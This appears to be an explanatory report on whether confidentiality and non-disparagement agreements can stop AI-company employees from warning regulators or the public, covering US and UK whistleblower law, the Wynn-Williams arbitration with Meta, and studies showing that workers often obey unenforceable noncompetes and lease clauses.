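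*McLaren Macomb* may not last. In 2024 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the hospital on the narrower ground of its other violations. The court left open whether the Board had interpreted the Act correctly, as the law firm Fredrikson points out. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance on *McLaren Macomb*, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). The Board applied the decision again in April 2026, but Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explains that the Board lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent.

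The Board now has a three-member Republican majority, after the Senate confirmed a third Republican on 7 August (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). On 26 August the general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, and Benesch (2026) identifies a pending case, *Valley Radiology*, in which she has argued for overruling it. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that Carey has also said clearing the Board's backlog comes before changing the law. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority's first reversal concerned discipline for workers' outbursts. No decision overruling *McLaren Macomb* had been reported by early December.

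A threat like OpenAI's might still be unlawful if the Board returns to its earlier test, which allowed secrecy and non-disparagement terms unless the circumstances of the offer were coercive. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the judge who first heard the case cleared the hospital's agreements because they were voluntary, went only to departing workers and "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". OpenAI's agreement, unlike the hospital's, put accrued benefits at risk.

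### The answer for each kind of disclosure

The table applies these rules to an employee in California. "Void" means the company could not use a confidentiality or non-disparagement term against that disclosure, even if the rest of the agreement remains in force.

| Recipient | Breach of law | Danger that breaks no law | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Void: Labor Code section 1102.5, SEC rules, public policy | Void where SB 53 applies; otherwise unsettled, with only public policy to rely on | Void: National Labor Relations Act, Labor Code section 232.5 |
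| Legislator | Void for unlawful acts in the workplace (Silenced No More Act), shareholder fraud at listed companies (Sarbanes-Oxley) and requested testimony about crimes (Civil Code); otherwise unsettled | Unsettled for informal conversations; a valid subpoena overrides the term | Void as a condition of employment (section 232.5); void in severance agreements for non-supervisors while *McLaren Macomb* stands |
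| Colleagues | Void: section 1102.5 for managers and investigators, Silenced No More Act for others | Valid if the company restricts the information to certain staff (ordinary contract law), though many NDAs forbid only outside disclosure; SB 53 protects some internal reports | Void, on the same authority as for legislators |
| Press or public | Void for unlawful acts in the workplace (Silenced No More Act); otherwise unsettled | Usually valid (ordinary contract law); a public policy defence is possible but unsettled | Void, on the same authority as for legislators, except for trade secrets |

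In the earlier example, an engineer's company releases a model that could plan cyberattacks. If the company lied to investors about the test, the engineer can give the results to the SEC despite the NDA. A separate federal immunity covers trade secrets disclosed to officials in confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. If the company didn't lie or break the law, SB 53 may still protect the engineer for reporting the results to the authorities. But giving the same results to a newspaper would probably break a valid contract.

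Many of AI companies' terms are therefore unenforceable against an employee who reports to a regulator, but may be enforceable against one who warns the public, which is what the "right to warn" signatories wanted to be free to do.

The US Constitution does not close this gap. The First Amendment restricts the government, and people can generally give up some of their freedom to speak by contract. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a political consultant from suing two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him.

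### UK law and section 43J

Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as" it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure, and leaves the rest of the agreement in force. The section applies to employment contracts and exit agreements, and it covers former workers.

UK law defines a protected disclosure more broadly than California's general statute. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed problems. These include a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. A DeepMind engineer who learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not have to identify an offence.

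The conditions are stricter for disclosures outside the company. To report to a regulator or other body on an official list, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. Members of Parliament are on the list for any matter assigned to another listed body. A worker who goes to the press must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Usually the worker must have raised the matter with the employer or a listed body first, or have grounds to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

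Section 43J protects disclosures of information, and a moral objection to facts that are already public may not count as one. Sofia Liguori criticised DeepMind's work for the Pentagon and Google's contract with Israel, both of which had been in the news. If a court found that she had disclosed no information of the required kind, section 43J would not release her from the ban on criticism, and she would have to rely on other defences and on Google's promise not to enforce the ban.

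English judges can also refuse to protect confidential information when the public interest in disclosing it outweighs the interest in keeping it secret. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees had given the press internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser used by the police. The Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to publish material from the documents because drivers might be wrongly convicted, even though no one had shown that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. Internal test results for an AI model could raise a similar issue. But the court was deciding whether to block publication before a trial, so the case is weaker support for employees whose company sues them for damages after a disclosure.

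The government plans to go further for victims of crime or workplace harassment. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said they would be free to speak to anyone despite having signed an NDA, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). As he described it, the change would not cover an engineer's warning about an AI model. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Meta director, called for protection for AI insiders too in a lecture in London that week, but she could not discuss her own case.

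### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement after Meta, then called Facebook, fired her in 2017. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or its officers, and agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, so she cannot easily argue that she received nothing for her promise.

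Meta asked for an emergency order on 7 March 2025, four days before Wynn-Williams's memoir came out. She did not attend the hearing. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief by her lawyers, argues that she missed it because Meta sent notice only to an email address she had not used for years. The emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win, KQED reported. His order banned her from making disparaging comments whether or not she thought them true, according to The Washington Times (2025). Her publisher, Macmillan, had signed no agreement with Meta and kept promoting the book, Fortune (2025) reported.

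Later that month, the arbitrator refused to lift the order. According to the brief, he suggested that Wynn-Williams could not even talk informally with American or European legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later.

In 2026 a second arbitrator, who is to decide the full case, warned her not to appear anywhere she knew the book would be on sale if her presence was likely to increase sales. That May, she sat on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales and said nothing. Meta asked for penalties for that appearance too, and is also claiming $50,000 for each breach of the original agreement.

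Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026. She argues in *SWW Complaint* (2026) that she signed under duress, that the agreement violates California public policy, and that a federal law on sexual harassment cases frees her from arbitration. Meta replied that she was using the legal process "to sell books", according to Fortune (2026). The court has held a hearing, but no ruling had been reported by early December. The order was then almost 21 months old, and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still silenced by it.

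Her case is weaker than a junior AI researcher's would be today, because as a director she was probably not covered by the National Labor Relations Act, and she signed before the Silenced No More Act existed. Her lawyers cite a July 2024 labour board ruling that struck down a less restrictive clause in another Meta separation agreement. The order against her is provisional and a final decision could reverse it, but it has kept her from discussing her book for most of the time it has been in print.

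She had also relied on the company's public statements. In 2022 Meta told its shareholders that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful conduct at work. Her lawyers say she took this to mean she could speak about the harassment she reports suffering there. Meta still took her to arbitration, which is a reason for caution about Google's promise to its DeepMind staff.

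### Why an arbitrator may decide differently from a court

Calling a term unenforceable means predicting that a judge would refuse to enforce it. If the contract contains an arbitration clause, a judge may never consider the question. Outsiders cannot tell how many AI companies use such clauses.

An arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law as a court. But arbitrators usually work in private, and their decisions do not bind anyone in a later case. If an arbitrator finds a non-disparagement term void, other employees who signed the same term may never find out.

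An arbitrator's mistakes are also hard to correct. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a judge can cancel an award for a few reasons, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers granted by the contract, but not for an ordinary error of law. In *McNeil v. International Business Machines Corp* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the standard of review as "exceptionally deferential". *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit ruled in May 2026 that a former Tesla employee had not met the "high bar" for overturning an award. An employee with a good public policy defence could therefore lose in arbitration and have no effective appeal.

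Wynn-Williams's lawyers are trying to get around this by arguing that the emergency arbitrator exceeded his powers. Under the arbitration rules in her contract, an arbitrator can grant only remedies that a court could grant. American judges very rarely forbid future speech before a trial, because the First Amendment limits what they may order. Her lawyers conclude that an arbitrator can't either. If the court agrees, companies will find it harder to get quick gag orders from arbitrators, but they could still claim damages after an employee has spoken.

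Her other route out of arbitration would be closed to most AI researchers. A 2022 federal law lets workers take sexual harassment disputes to court even if they have agreed to arbitrate, and she says her disclosures concern harassment by Meta executives. A researcher worried about a model would normally have no such claim. A New York federal judge sent a former Meta manager to arbitration even though his case was about reports of sex bias, because his lawsuit did not adequately allege sexual harassment (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports*, 2025). A proposed federal law would prevent arbitration clauses from overriding its protections for AI whistleblowers (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

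An arbitration agreement does not bind a regulator, because the regulator has signed no contract with the company. The SEC can investigate what an employee reports and take action if the company tries to obstruct the report. No agency does this for an employee who warns the public instead, and that employee may have to defend the warning before an arbitrator whose legal errors no court will correct.

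## Do workers obey terms that a court would not uphold?

Many workers obey terms that a court would not uphold, at least when the term is a noncompete. To test this, one team surveyed about 11,500 American workers and compared states where courts enforce noncompetes with states where they do not. Another team sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly varied whether the contract included a noncompete.

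### How common noncompetes are where they are void

California has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since 1872, yet employers there use them about as often as employers elsewhere. In a research brief, Starr, a University of Maryland professor who worked on both studies, cites a 2017 survey of 634 private firms. Of the firms based in California, 29.3% had every worker sign a noncompete, compared with 31.8% nationally. Workers in California report signing noncompetes at slightly above the national rate, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication.

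Nearly every nationally representative study has found the same pattern. But some studies of highly skilled jobs have found that noncompetes are more common where courts enforce them. Employers of specialists may pay more attention to the law or have better lawyers.

### The survey of 11,505 workers

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, asked whether noncompetes affect workers even where they have no legal force. They used a 2014 online survey of 11,505 people aged 18 to 75 who were unemployed or worked in the private sector or public healthcare. Their *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2021) describes the survey more fully and estimates that 18% of the workforce had a noncompete at the time and 38% had signed one at some point.

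Those figures are partly estimates, because many people do not know what they have signed. About 30% of respondents could not or would not say whether they had a noncompete, mostly because they had never heard of noncompetes. The researchers estimated how many of them had one from the answers of similar people who did know. Among respondents who knew they had ever signed a noncompete, 8.8% had signed at least one without realising it at the time.

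Online surveys also attract people who aren't typical of the workforce. Between 2% and 23% of eligible people completed this one, depending on how one counts the invitations. The researchers weighted the answers to match census data on the workforce and removed duplicate and careless responses. They also advertised the survey as being about "work experiences", so people with a grievance about noncompetes had no special reason to take part. The results in the 2021 paper held up when the researchers excluded everyone who said they took part to discuss noncompetes.

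A draft of the 2020 paper *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, which Prescott presented at Stanford in 2018, reports that workers with a noncompete had been in their jobs about half a year longer than similar workers without one. They also put their chance of leaving for a competitor within a year about 2.5 percentage points below the 12.8% average among workers without one. Neither gap varied much with how readily a state's courts enforce noncompetes.

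### Where a noncompete changes the outcome

A noncompete could keep workers in their jobs because they stop looking for jobs at competitors, because competitors stop making them offers, or because they turn those offers down. Starr and colleagues examined each possibility separately.

The researchers found no evidence that competitors avoid people with noncompetes. In the draft, people with noncompetes were 4.3 percentage points more likely than other workers to have received an offer from a competitor in the past year. Among the other workers, 9.2% had received one. The researchers doubted that noncompetes caused the difference. Employers may ask their most sought-after staff to sign them.

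The evidence on job searches is less settled. The published paper reports no difference in search activity. The draft reported that people with noncompetes put more of their search effort into companies outside their field, and Starr still describes this shift in his brief. If the shift is real, some workers rule out competitors before they receive any offer.

The effect was clearest among workers who had a job offer. The survey asked people who had turned down an offer from a competitor whether their noncompete was a factor, and 41.4% said yes, according to the draft. The share was similar for people with and without a university degree. The 41.4% figure combines all states, but Starr writes that workers cited their noncompete at "similar rates" where courts enforce noncompetes and where they do not. His brief does not give separate percentages for the two groups of states.

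The 41% figure does not apply to everyone who signs a noncompete, because only about a fifth of the sample had received an offer from a competitor. Of all respondents who had ever signed one, 67.4% said that it had never affected a decision to move or stay at any point in their career. Many presumably never wanted to join a competitor, and others joined one anyway.

### Why the similarity between states matters

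Suppose an engineer in Boston and an engineer in San Diego sign the same one-year noncompete, and each later turns down a better offer from a competitor because of it. The Boston engineer may be sensibly avoiding a lawsuit that the employer could win, but the San Diego engineer has given up a better job to comply with a term that California courts would not enforce.

Starr and colleagues found that workers with noncompetes change jobs less often, both in states that enforce these terms, such as Massachusetts, and in states that do not, such as California. In both kinds of state, workers often give the noncompete as a reason for declining offers from competitors. This suggests that the signed document affects workers more than the law does. One likely reason is that workers tend to believe void noncompetes are binding, as Prescott and Starr (2024) document in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract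 Enforceability*.

However, the contrast between states is less sharp than it looks. In states that enforce noncompetes, courts generally uphold only reasonable ones, so many workers there have also signed terms that a judge would reject. Some California employers write contracts governed by another state's law and hope to sue there. Californians who worry about a lawsuit may therefore be overestimating a real risk.

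### Are people who sign noncompetes different?

Another possible explanation for the similarity is that good employers are more likely to use noncompetes, and their staff stay because they like working there. Comparing states cannot rule this out, since signers would then stay longer in both Boston and San Diego even if no one thought about the contract.

Starr and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by comparing answers from the same person. Someone who stays because the job is pleasant should be reluctant to leave for any other company, competitor or not. But relative to a move elsewhere, people with noncompetes were 3.3 percentage points less likely to expect a move to a competitor, a difference that general contentment at work does not easily explain.

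Most results changed little when the researchers also accounted for how often people had changed jobs in the past, how much poaching went on at their company and in their industry, and whether they handled trade secrets or clients. The researchers then calculated how strong unmeasured differences would have to be to explain the results away. For most findings, these differences would have to matter more than everything the survey had measured. This was not true of the finding that signers reported more recruitment and job offers, which supports the researchers' doubts about it.

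Evidence from an experiment would be stronger, because the survey could not show what the same people would have done without a noncompete. The researchers advise treating many of their comparisons as descriptive.

### Can people explain their own decisions?

The 41.4% figure comes from asking workers directly why they declined an offer, so it doesn't depend on comparing different people. But workers may not remember their reasons, or may prefer a flattering explanation. Someone who was nervous about starting a new job might sincerely blame the contract.

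The survey asked whether the noncompete was "a factor", so someone who would have declined anyway because of the salary could truthfully say yes. Without the noncompete, probably fewer than 41.4% of those who declined would have accepted. But the figure leaves out anyone the contract kept from applying to a competitor.

Starr and colleagues checked the answers in two ways. First, they asked people with noncompetes, including those who had never had a competing offer, whether the contract would be a factor if they received one, and 47.7% said it would. This question doesn't depend on memory, but people don't always predict their own behaviour well. Second, they found that workers who were sure their employer would sue and win were 54 percentage points more likely to blame the contract for turning down an offer than workers who expected neither a lawsuit nor a ruling for the employer. We would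 expect this if people answered honestly, but it could also mean that people who had turned down a good job later persuaded themselves that the legal danger had been serious.

### An experiment with freelance recruiters

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) avoided these problems by choosing at random who received a noncompete. In 2023 they worked with two American investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. Firm A offered short-term work to 13,851 freelance recruiters, who find and assess job candidates for companies. The first task was to review eight résumés for a real vacancy at $25 or $60 an hour, with pay capped at one hour. The contract stayed open afterwards, and many recruiters hoped it would lead to more work.

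Every recruiter received an eight-page contract containing a confidentiality agreement. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- One had no noncompete.
- One had a noncompete on page 7, where Firm A had previously put it. The email offering the job did not mention it.
- One had the same noncompete on page 1. The email mentioned it, and the recruiter had to sign it separately.

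The noncompete was very broad for an hour's work. It prohibited the recruiter from working anywhere in the United States for six months for a business that competed with Firm A, including businesses in finance, technology, healthcare and publishing.

About four weeks after the recruiters finished, Firm B offered them similar work. Roughly four weeks after that, Firm A sent them a reminder of their contractual obligations, as companies often do when someone leaves. Firm B then told them it was still interested. This let the researchers compare the recruiters' behavior before and after the reminder.

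Firm A had secretly agreed never to sue anyone. The recruiters did not know this, so the threat of a lawsuit seemed as real to them as it would under any other contract.

### What the noncompete did

Few of the recruiters read page 7 of their contracts. Among those who opened the version with a noncompete on that page, half spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page. About a third of those whose contracts had ordinary terms or a noncompete on page 7 skipped it. Because they work in hiring, these recruiters should know more about employment contracts than most people.

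When the noncompete was on page 1, recruiters noticed it and were 15% less likely to sign than those offered no noncompete. Firm A would have had to pay about $12 more an hour to get as many of them to complete the job. But people who signed a noncompete were not paid more on average than people who signed without one. That undercuts the common defence that workers accept noncompetes in return for higher pay.

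The noncompete had no detectable effect on whether recruiters worked for Firm B before Firm A's reminder, but it had a large effect afterward. The table covers everyone who was offered the first job, most of whom never took it.

| Outcome | No noncompete | Noncompete on page 7 | Noncompete on page 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a contract with Firm B after the reminder | 5% | 52% lower | 36% lower |
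| Average earnings from both firms | $6.51 | 12% lower | 17% lower |
| Shared Firm A's résumés with Firm B before the reminder | About 1% | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The percentages in the first two rows are losses measured against the group that never had a noncompete, although the abstract presents them as gains from removing it. A 52% loss means removing the noncompete from page 7 roughly doubled the share of people working for Firm B.

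The percentages in the first row are small because most people ignored Firm A's original offer. Among recruiters who did the first job without a noncompete, 39% had a contract with Firm B after the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that signing a noncompete lowered this share by 20 percentage points for the page 7 version and 12 points for the page 1 version.

The more prominent noncompete deterred fewer people from joining Firm B, probably because recruiters who took such terms seriously had already refused to sign it. Those who signed may not have expected Firm A to enforce it. When the noncompete was on page 7, people who had not looked signed without knowing about it, and some of them were cautious people who would otherwise have refused.

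A comparison of 314 recruiters who signed without opening page 7 isolates the effect of learning about a noncompete. Some had agreed to a noncompete and some had not, but none had seen whether their contract contained one, so the clause could not have influenced who signed. Before the reminder, the two groups were about equally likely to work for Firm B, though the sample was small. Afterwards, those who had just learned of their noncompete were 12 percentage points less likely to work for Firm B than those without one, and they earned 14% less from the two firms combined.

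At the end of the experiment, Firm A released some recruiters, again chosen at random, from their noncompetes early. They were 20% more likely to apply for another job in finance than recruiters still waiting for release, so lifting the restriction eased the effect that had appeared when Firm A imposed it.

The lost earnings were only a few dollars per recruiter, because the jobs were short. The recruiters might also have made up the money elsewhere. The researchers found no sign of this in records from the platform that handled the contracts, but they could not see work arranged outside it.

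### Did removing the noncompete leak secrets?

Employers often say they need noncompetes to protect confidential information. The experiment gave recruiters an easy way to leak such information. Firm B wanted candidates for a job like the one at Firm A, so a recruiter could finish the task by forwarding Firm A's résumés. The researchers had slightly altered the text of those résumés, which let them tell leaked copies from résumés that a recruiter had found independently.

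About 4% of the recruiters who had completed Firm A's task leaked at least one of its résumés. Removing the noncompete did not raise that share, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small increase. Experts the researchers asked to predict the results expected much more leaking and thought noncompetes would reduce it.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that a confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect secrets, but their experiment did not test this because every recruiter had signed one. The other 96% may have kept quiet because of the agreement, because they thought sharing the résumés would be wrong, or because finding new candidates was not much trouble. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a group with no confidentiality agreement. Recruiters might also treat a valuable technical design differently from a résumé.

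### Were the recruiters' noncompetes enforceable?

The noncompetes might have been enforceable for many of the recruiters. About 70% of the 29,005 freelancers in the sampling pool lived in states that allow courts to enforce noncompetes. The researchers invited a larger proportion of people from the other states, which lowered that share to about 57% among those who received an offer.

The contract also said that Florida law applied and that any dispute had to be heard in Florida, where courts do enforce noncompetes. California protects employees from clauses that impose another state's law and courts, but the recruiters were freelancers, so one in Los Angeles could not have been certain that California law would apply. Even in Florida, a judge might have refused to enforce a nationwide ban across several industries in return for an hour's work.

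Cowgill and colleagues found no meaningful difference between recruiters from the two kinds of state in how many took Firm A's job or how many later worked for Firm B. They conclude that noncompetes reduce movement whether or not a court would enforce them. The results support this less strongly than they support the overall finding, because only 1,646 people completed the first job, and dividing them by state leaves smaller groups in which a moderate difference could go undetected.

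The experiment firmly establishes that a noncompete can deter people even when the employer does not intend to sue. But that employer's contract may still be valid, and a worker who obeys it may be acting sensibly. The survey is better evidence about void terms, because it included many workers who had signed noncompetes in states that refuse to enforce them.

### From changing jobs to speaking out

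The survey covers ordinary jobs across the whole country, including careers that people had spent years building, but it cannot fully separate the effect of a noncompete from existing differences between people who sign one and people who don't. The experiment can separate them, but it covers only freelancers doing very short jobs. Because the two studies' results agree, workers probably do not ignore terms that a court would reject.

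The survey and the experiment also both suggest that reminders make noncompetes more effective. In the survey, when an employer knew about a competitor's offer and reminded the worker of the noncompete, the worker was 39 percentage points more likely to cite it as a reason for declining. Employers may have sent reminders mainly to people they were ready to sue, so the survey alone could not show that the reminders caused the difference. In the experiment, Firm A reminded everyone of what they had signed, and the noncompete had an effect only after that. A term that an employee has forgotten may have little effect until the company brings it up, for instance in resignation paperwork.

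But both studies measured whether people changed jobs, which is a different choice from whether to criticise a company. A worker who breaks a noncompete gets a new salary, and the new employer may pay for a lawyer. Someone who warns the public about a dangerous product usually gets neither, so a similar threat could deter more people. It could also deter fewer, because people who believe lives are at risk may take a risk they would not take for a slightly better job. Evidence about noncompetes cannot show which effect is larger, so researchers have had to study confidentiality agreements separately.

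## Why do workers obey such terms, and why do employers keep using them?

Workers may obey an unenforceable term because they think it is valid, because they fear a lawsuit even if they would win it, because they feel they should keep a promise, or because they worry about their reputation. The evidence best supports the first reason, followed by fear of a lawsuit. These two are hard to separate, since people who think a term is valid also expect their employer to enforce it. Employers risk very little by including such a term, whether or not they know it is unenforceable.

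### Most workers think the term is valid

Prescott and Starr used the 2014 survey of American workers to compare workers' beliefs about noncompetes with their state's law. Daniel Barnhizer summarised the results in a 2023 review for Jotwell, a site where legal academics recommend new scholarship. About 70% of employees in states that do not enforce noncompetes thought they were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do.

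Workers' beliefs about whether a term is enforceable therefore vary little with the law. Most seem to assume that whatever their contract says is enforceable, which is right in Florida but wrong in California. Some of the survey answers may have been guesses, because respondents had to answer even if they had never considered the question. But a worker with a job offer and no lawyer may well act on the same guess.

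Workers who wrongly thought their noncompete was enforceable put less effort into looking for jobs at competitors and thought their employer was more likely to sue if they joined one. Prescott and Starr conclude that this mistake probably causes workers to give up better jobs. The survey alone cannot establish the cause, because workers who do not want to leave also have little reason to learn the law. The researchers therefore told some workers the law, which changed their beliefs, but the noncompete still influenced their decisions.

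The mistake also tends to last, because workers who believe a noncompete is enforceable are less likely to apply to a competitor, whose recruiters might tell them it is void. Employers could correct the error, but they benefit from it. According to Barnhizer's review, among workers with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those with an unenforceable noncompete were reminded of it by their employer, compared with about a third of otherwise similar workers. Some of these employers may have misunderstood the law, but for those who understood it, a reminder was one of the few remaining ways to benefit from the term.

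### Renters who read a void clause

Testing whether void terms cause mistaken beliefs requires randomly assigning who reads them. Furth-Matzkin (2019) did this with apartment leases in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*.

In the first of three experiments, 397 Massachusetts residents imagined renting an apartment in Boston, and each read and signed a lease. The leases differed in one clause. One version correctly stated that the landlord was liable for damage caused by the landlord's negligence, another denied this liability, although Massachusetts law makes such a denial void, and a third did not mention the subject. The participants then imagined that rain had ruined their television after coming through a leaking roof they had complained about two months earlier. A repair would cost $200. They wrote down what they would do.

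In the second experiment, 105 people read the same leases and the same story, and were asked whether the law required the landlord to pay. They could look up the answer, and those who got it right earned a $2 bonus, which doubled their pay.

| Response | Correct clause | No clause | Void clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair without contacting the landlord (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
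| Would contact the landlord (first experiment) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Thought the landlord had to pay (second experiment) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web for the answer (second experiment) | 66% | 91% | 57% |

If a law made landlords delete void clauses, tenants would be left with a lease that did not mention the subject. The comparison between the last two columns is therefore more relevant than the one Furth-Matzkin emphasises, between the correct clause and the void one. The difference in willingness to pay is much smaller in this comparison, 16% against 23%, and could easily arise by chance in groups of about 130 people. Much of the larger gap between the correct and void clauses arose because the correct clause taught people their rights, which a deletion would not do.

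The void clause had a much clearer effect on what people believed. Only 32% of those who read it thought the landlord had to pay, less than half the share among those whose lease had no such clause. The clause also made people less likely to check. Even among those who read it and then searched the web, only 52% reached the right answer. Most searchers spent no more than ten minutes, and a tenant with more at stake might search longer.

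In the third experiment, Furth-Matzkin told a randomly chosen group of the 405 participants that landlords were legally responsible for such repairs and that no lease could remove this liability. Among people who had read the void clause, 22% of those without this information would simply pay, compared with 5% of those who had it. Most of the renters who gave up their claim therefore did so because they thought they had no claim. A general dislike of disputes cannot explain the drop, because it would have affected both groups equally.

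The experiments are useful here partly because fear of being sued, which complicates every study of noncompetes, plays little part in them, since a landlord cannot sue a tenant for asking for $200. For the same reason, the results don't show much about how an employee would weigh a real threat. The participants were also describing what they would do about an imaginary television, and they had read the lease because a researcher gave it to them. This last limitation may matter less than it seems, because in a separate survey that Furth-Matzkin cites, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had experienced a rental problem said it had led them to look at their lease. An employee who is thinking of criticising a company might likewise read the contract for the first time since signing it.

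### Fear of a lawsuit that the worker would win

A worker who knows a term is void can still have a good reason to obey it. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so a worker can win the case and still lose money. Suppose a worker is certain that a court would reject a noncompete, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the employer will sue anyway. If a defence would cost $60,000, the expected cost of taking a job with a competitor is $6,000, which could outweigh a small pay rise. Someone without $60,000 in savings may care more about the worst outcome than about the expected cost.

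In Cowgill and colleagues' model of noncompetes, once a worker knows about the clause, the deterrent equals the worker's estimate of the chance that the restriction will take effect, multiplied by the loss if it does. A restriction can take effect through threats as well as court rulings, so a worker who sees no chance of losing in court can still be deterred.

These fears have some basis. Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which GAO found that 31% of firms that use noncompetes with part-time workers had enforced them in the previous five years. The risk to any one worker is much lower, because that figure counts firms rather than workers.

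It is harder to show how many workers obey for this reason. Starr and colleagues found that people who expected their employer both to sue and to win were far more likely to blame a noncompete for turning down an offer. But those workers expected to lose, so the result does not show whether workers also fear a lawsuit they would win. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the law and psychology professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, described by Furth-Matzkin. Participants were still reluctant to take their claim to court when the contract contained a clause against it, even though they were told to assume that the clause rested on questionable legal grounds. This result and Prescott and Starr's finding that accurate information does not make a noncompete irrelevant suggest that mistaken belief is not the only reason workers obey. They may also fear the legal process or feel that they should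 honor what they signed.

### The duty to keep a promise

People often treat a contract as a moral commitment as well as a legal one. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) argues that this extends to terms they have not read. Most people think that agreeing to standard wording means less than agreeing to a term they negotiated, but would hold the signer fully responsible for both. *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) reports later experiments in which showing people harsh terms in advance did not change whether they accepted a deal, but did lead them to assume the terms were enforceable once they caused trouble. The moral and legal explanations therefore overlap, because a person who thinks "I signed it" may mean that breaking the promise would be wrong, that a court would uphold it, or both.

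*When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts* (Eigen, 2012) came closer to separating them. In an online experiment, participants who had agreed to an unpleasant task received a request to keep going that appealed to either morality, the law, social expectations or their own interests. The moral appeal worked best. People were also more likely to comply with a contract if they had helped negotiate it, even slightly, or had known about the term before agreeing.

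These findings suggest that employees should feel the least duty to obey forms they sign in a bundle on their first day, and the most duty to obey an exit agreement they negotiated as senior employees. But keeping the promise in Eigen's experiment only meant continuing with a dull online task. An employee who keeps quiet about a serious danger may let other people come to great harm, and so may feel a duty to warn that conflicts with the duty to keep the promise. The experiment did not include such a conflict.

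The experiment with freelance recruiters gives reason to doubt that workers obey noncompetes mainly because they feel bound by their promises. Before the first firm's reminder, the noncompete had no detectable effect even on recruiters who had signed it separately and so knew what they had promised. If a sense of obligation were enough, it should have deterred them from the start. The test is imperfect, because the recruiters who took such promises most seriously may have refused to sign, and a reminder can prompt guilt as well as fear of legal action.

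### Worry about reputation

Reputation is the explanation with the least evidence. A worker may obey a void term because the old employer could give a bad reference, or because a new one might distrust somebody who breaks agreements. Prescott and Starr list reputational damage among the reasons an employee might comply despite knowing the law. Furth-Matzkin similarly notes that tenants may pay for a repair to stay on good terms with the landlord, but neither source measures how often this happens.

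The recruiters had such a motive too. Of those who finished Firm A's task, 97% kept the contract open, and 26% asked about further work or said they were ready for it. Some may have turned down the competitor after the reminder because they hoped for another assignment, not because they expected a lawsuit. Firm A released some recruiters early, but this does not show which reason mattered, because a release removes the legal threat and also signals that the firm will not mind if they work for the competitor.

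To isolate the effect of reputation, a researcher could randomly vary whether the former employer would find out about a breach, while making clear to all participants that it could not sue. Until someone does this, reputation is a plausible reason for obeying, but the size of its effect is unknown. Workers may also obey for several of these reasons at once.

### What an unenforceable term costs the employer

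Adding an unenforceable term to a contract costs an employer almost nothing, and the employer gains if workers obey it. Even if a worker challenges the term and a court refuses to enforce it, the employer usually loses only its legal fees. In *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that this is why contracts contain so many void terms. A few statutes punish the use of particular terms, but contract law has no general penalty for including unenforceable ones.

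Wilf-Townsend contrasts this with advertising. A sports equipment company may have to pay if it falsely advertises its products' safety features. If its contract instead wrongly states that customers can never claim damages, it normally pays nothing for the false statement, although customers may rely on it just as much. Courts justify the difference with the fiction that everyone knows the law and therefore cannot be deceived about it. Prescott and Starr's survey shows that this assumption is far from true.

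The employer can also find out whether a term is valid much more easily than a worker can. A company with 5,000 employees on the same contract can pay a lawyer to check it once. If the company does not, each employee has to hire a lawyer or guess. Wilf-Townsend would therefore penalise large organisations that put clearly unenforceable terms in their standard contracts.

### Courts that trim excessive terms

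When a noncompete is too broad, many courts narrow it and enforce what remains. Lawyers call this "blue-pencilling" when the judge only crosses out words, but some American judges go further and rewrite the term.
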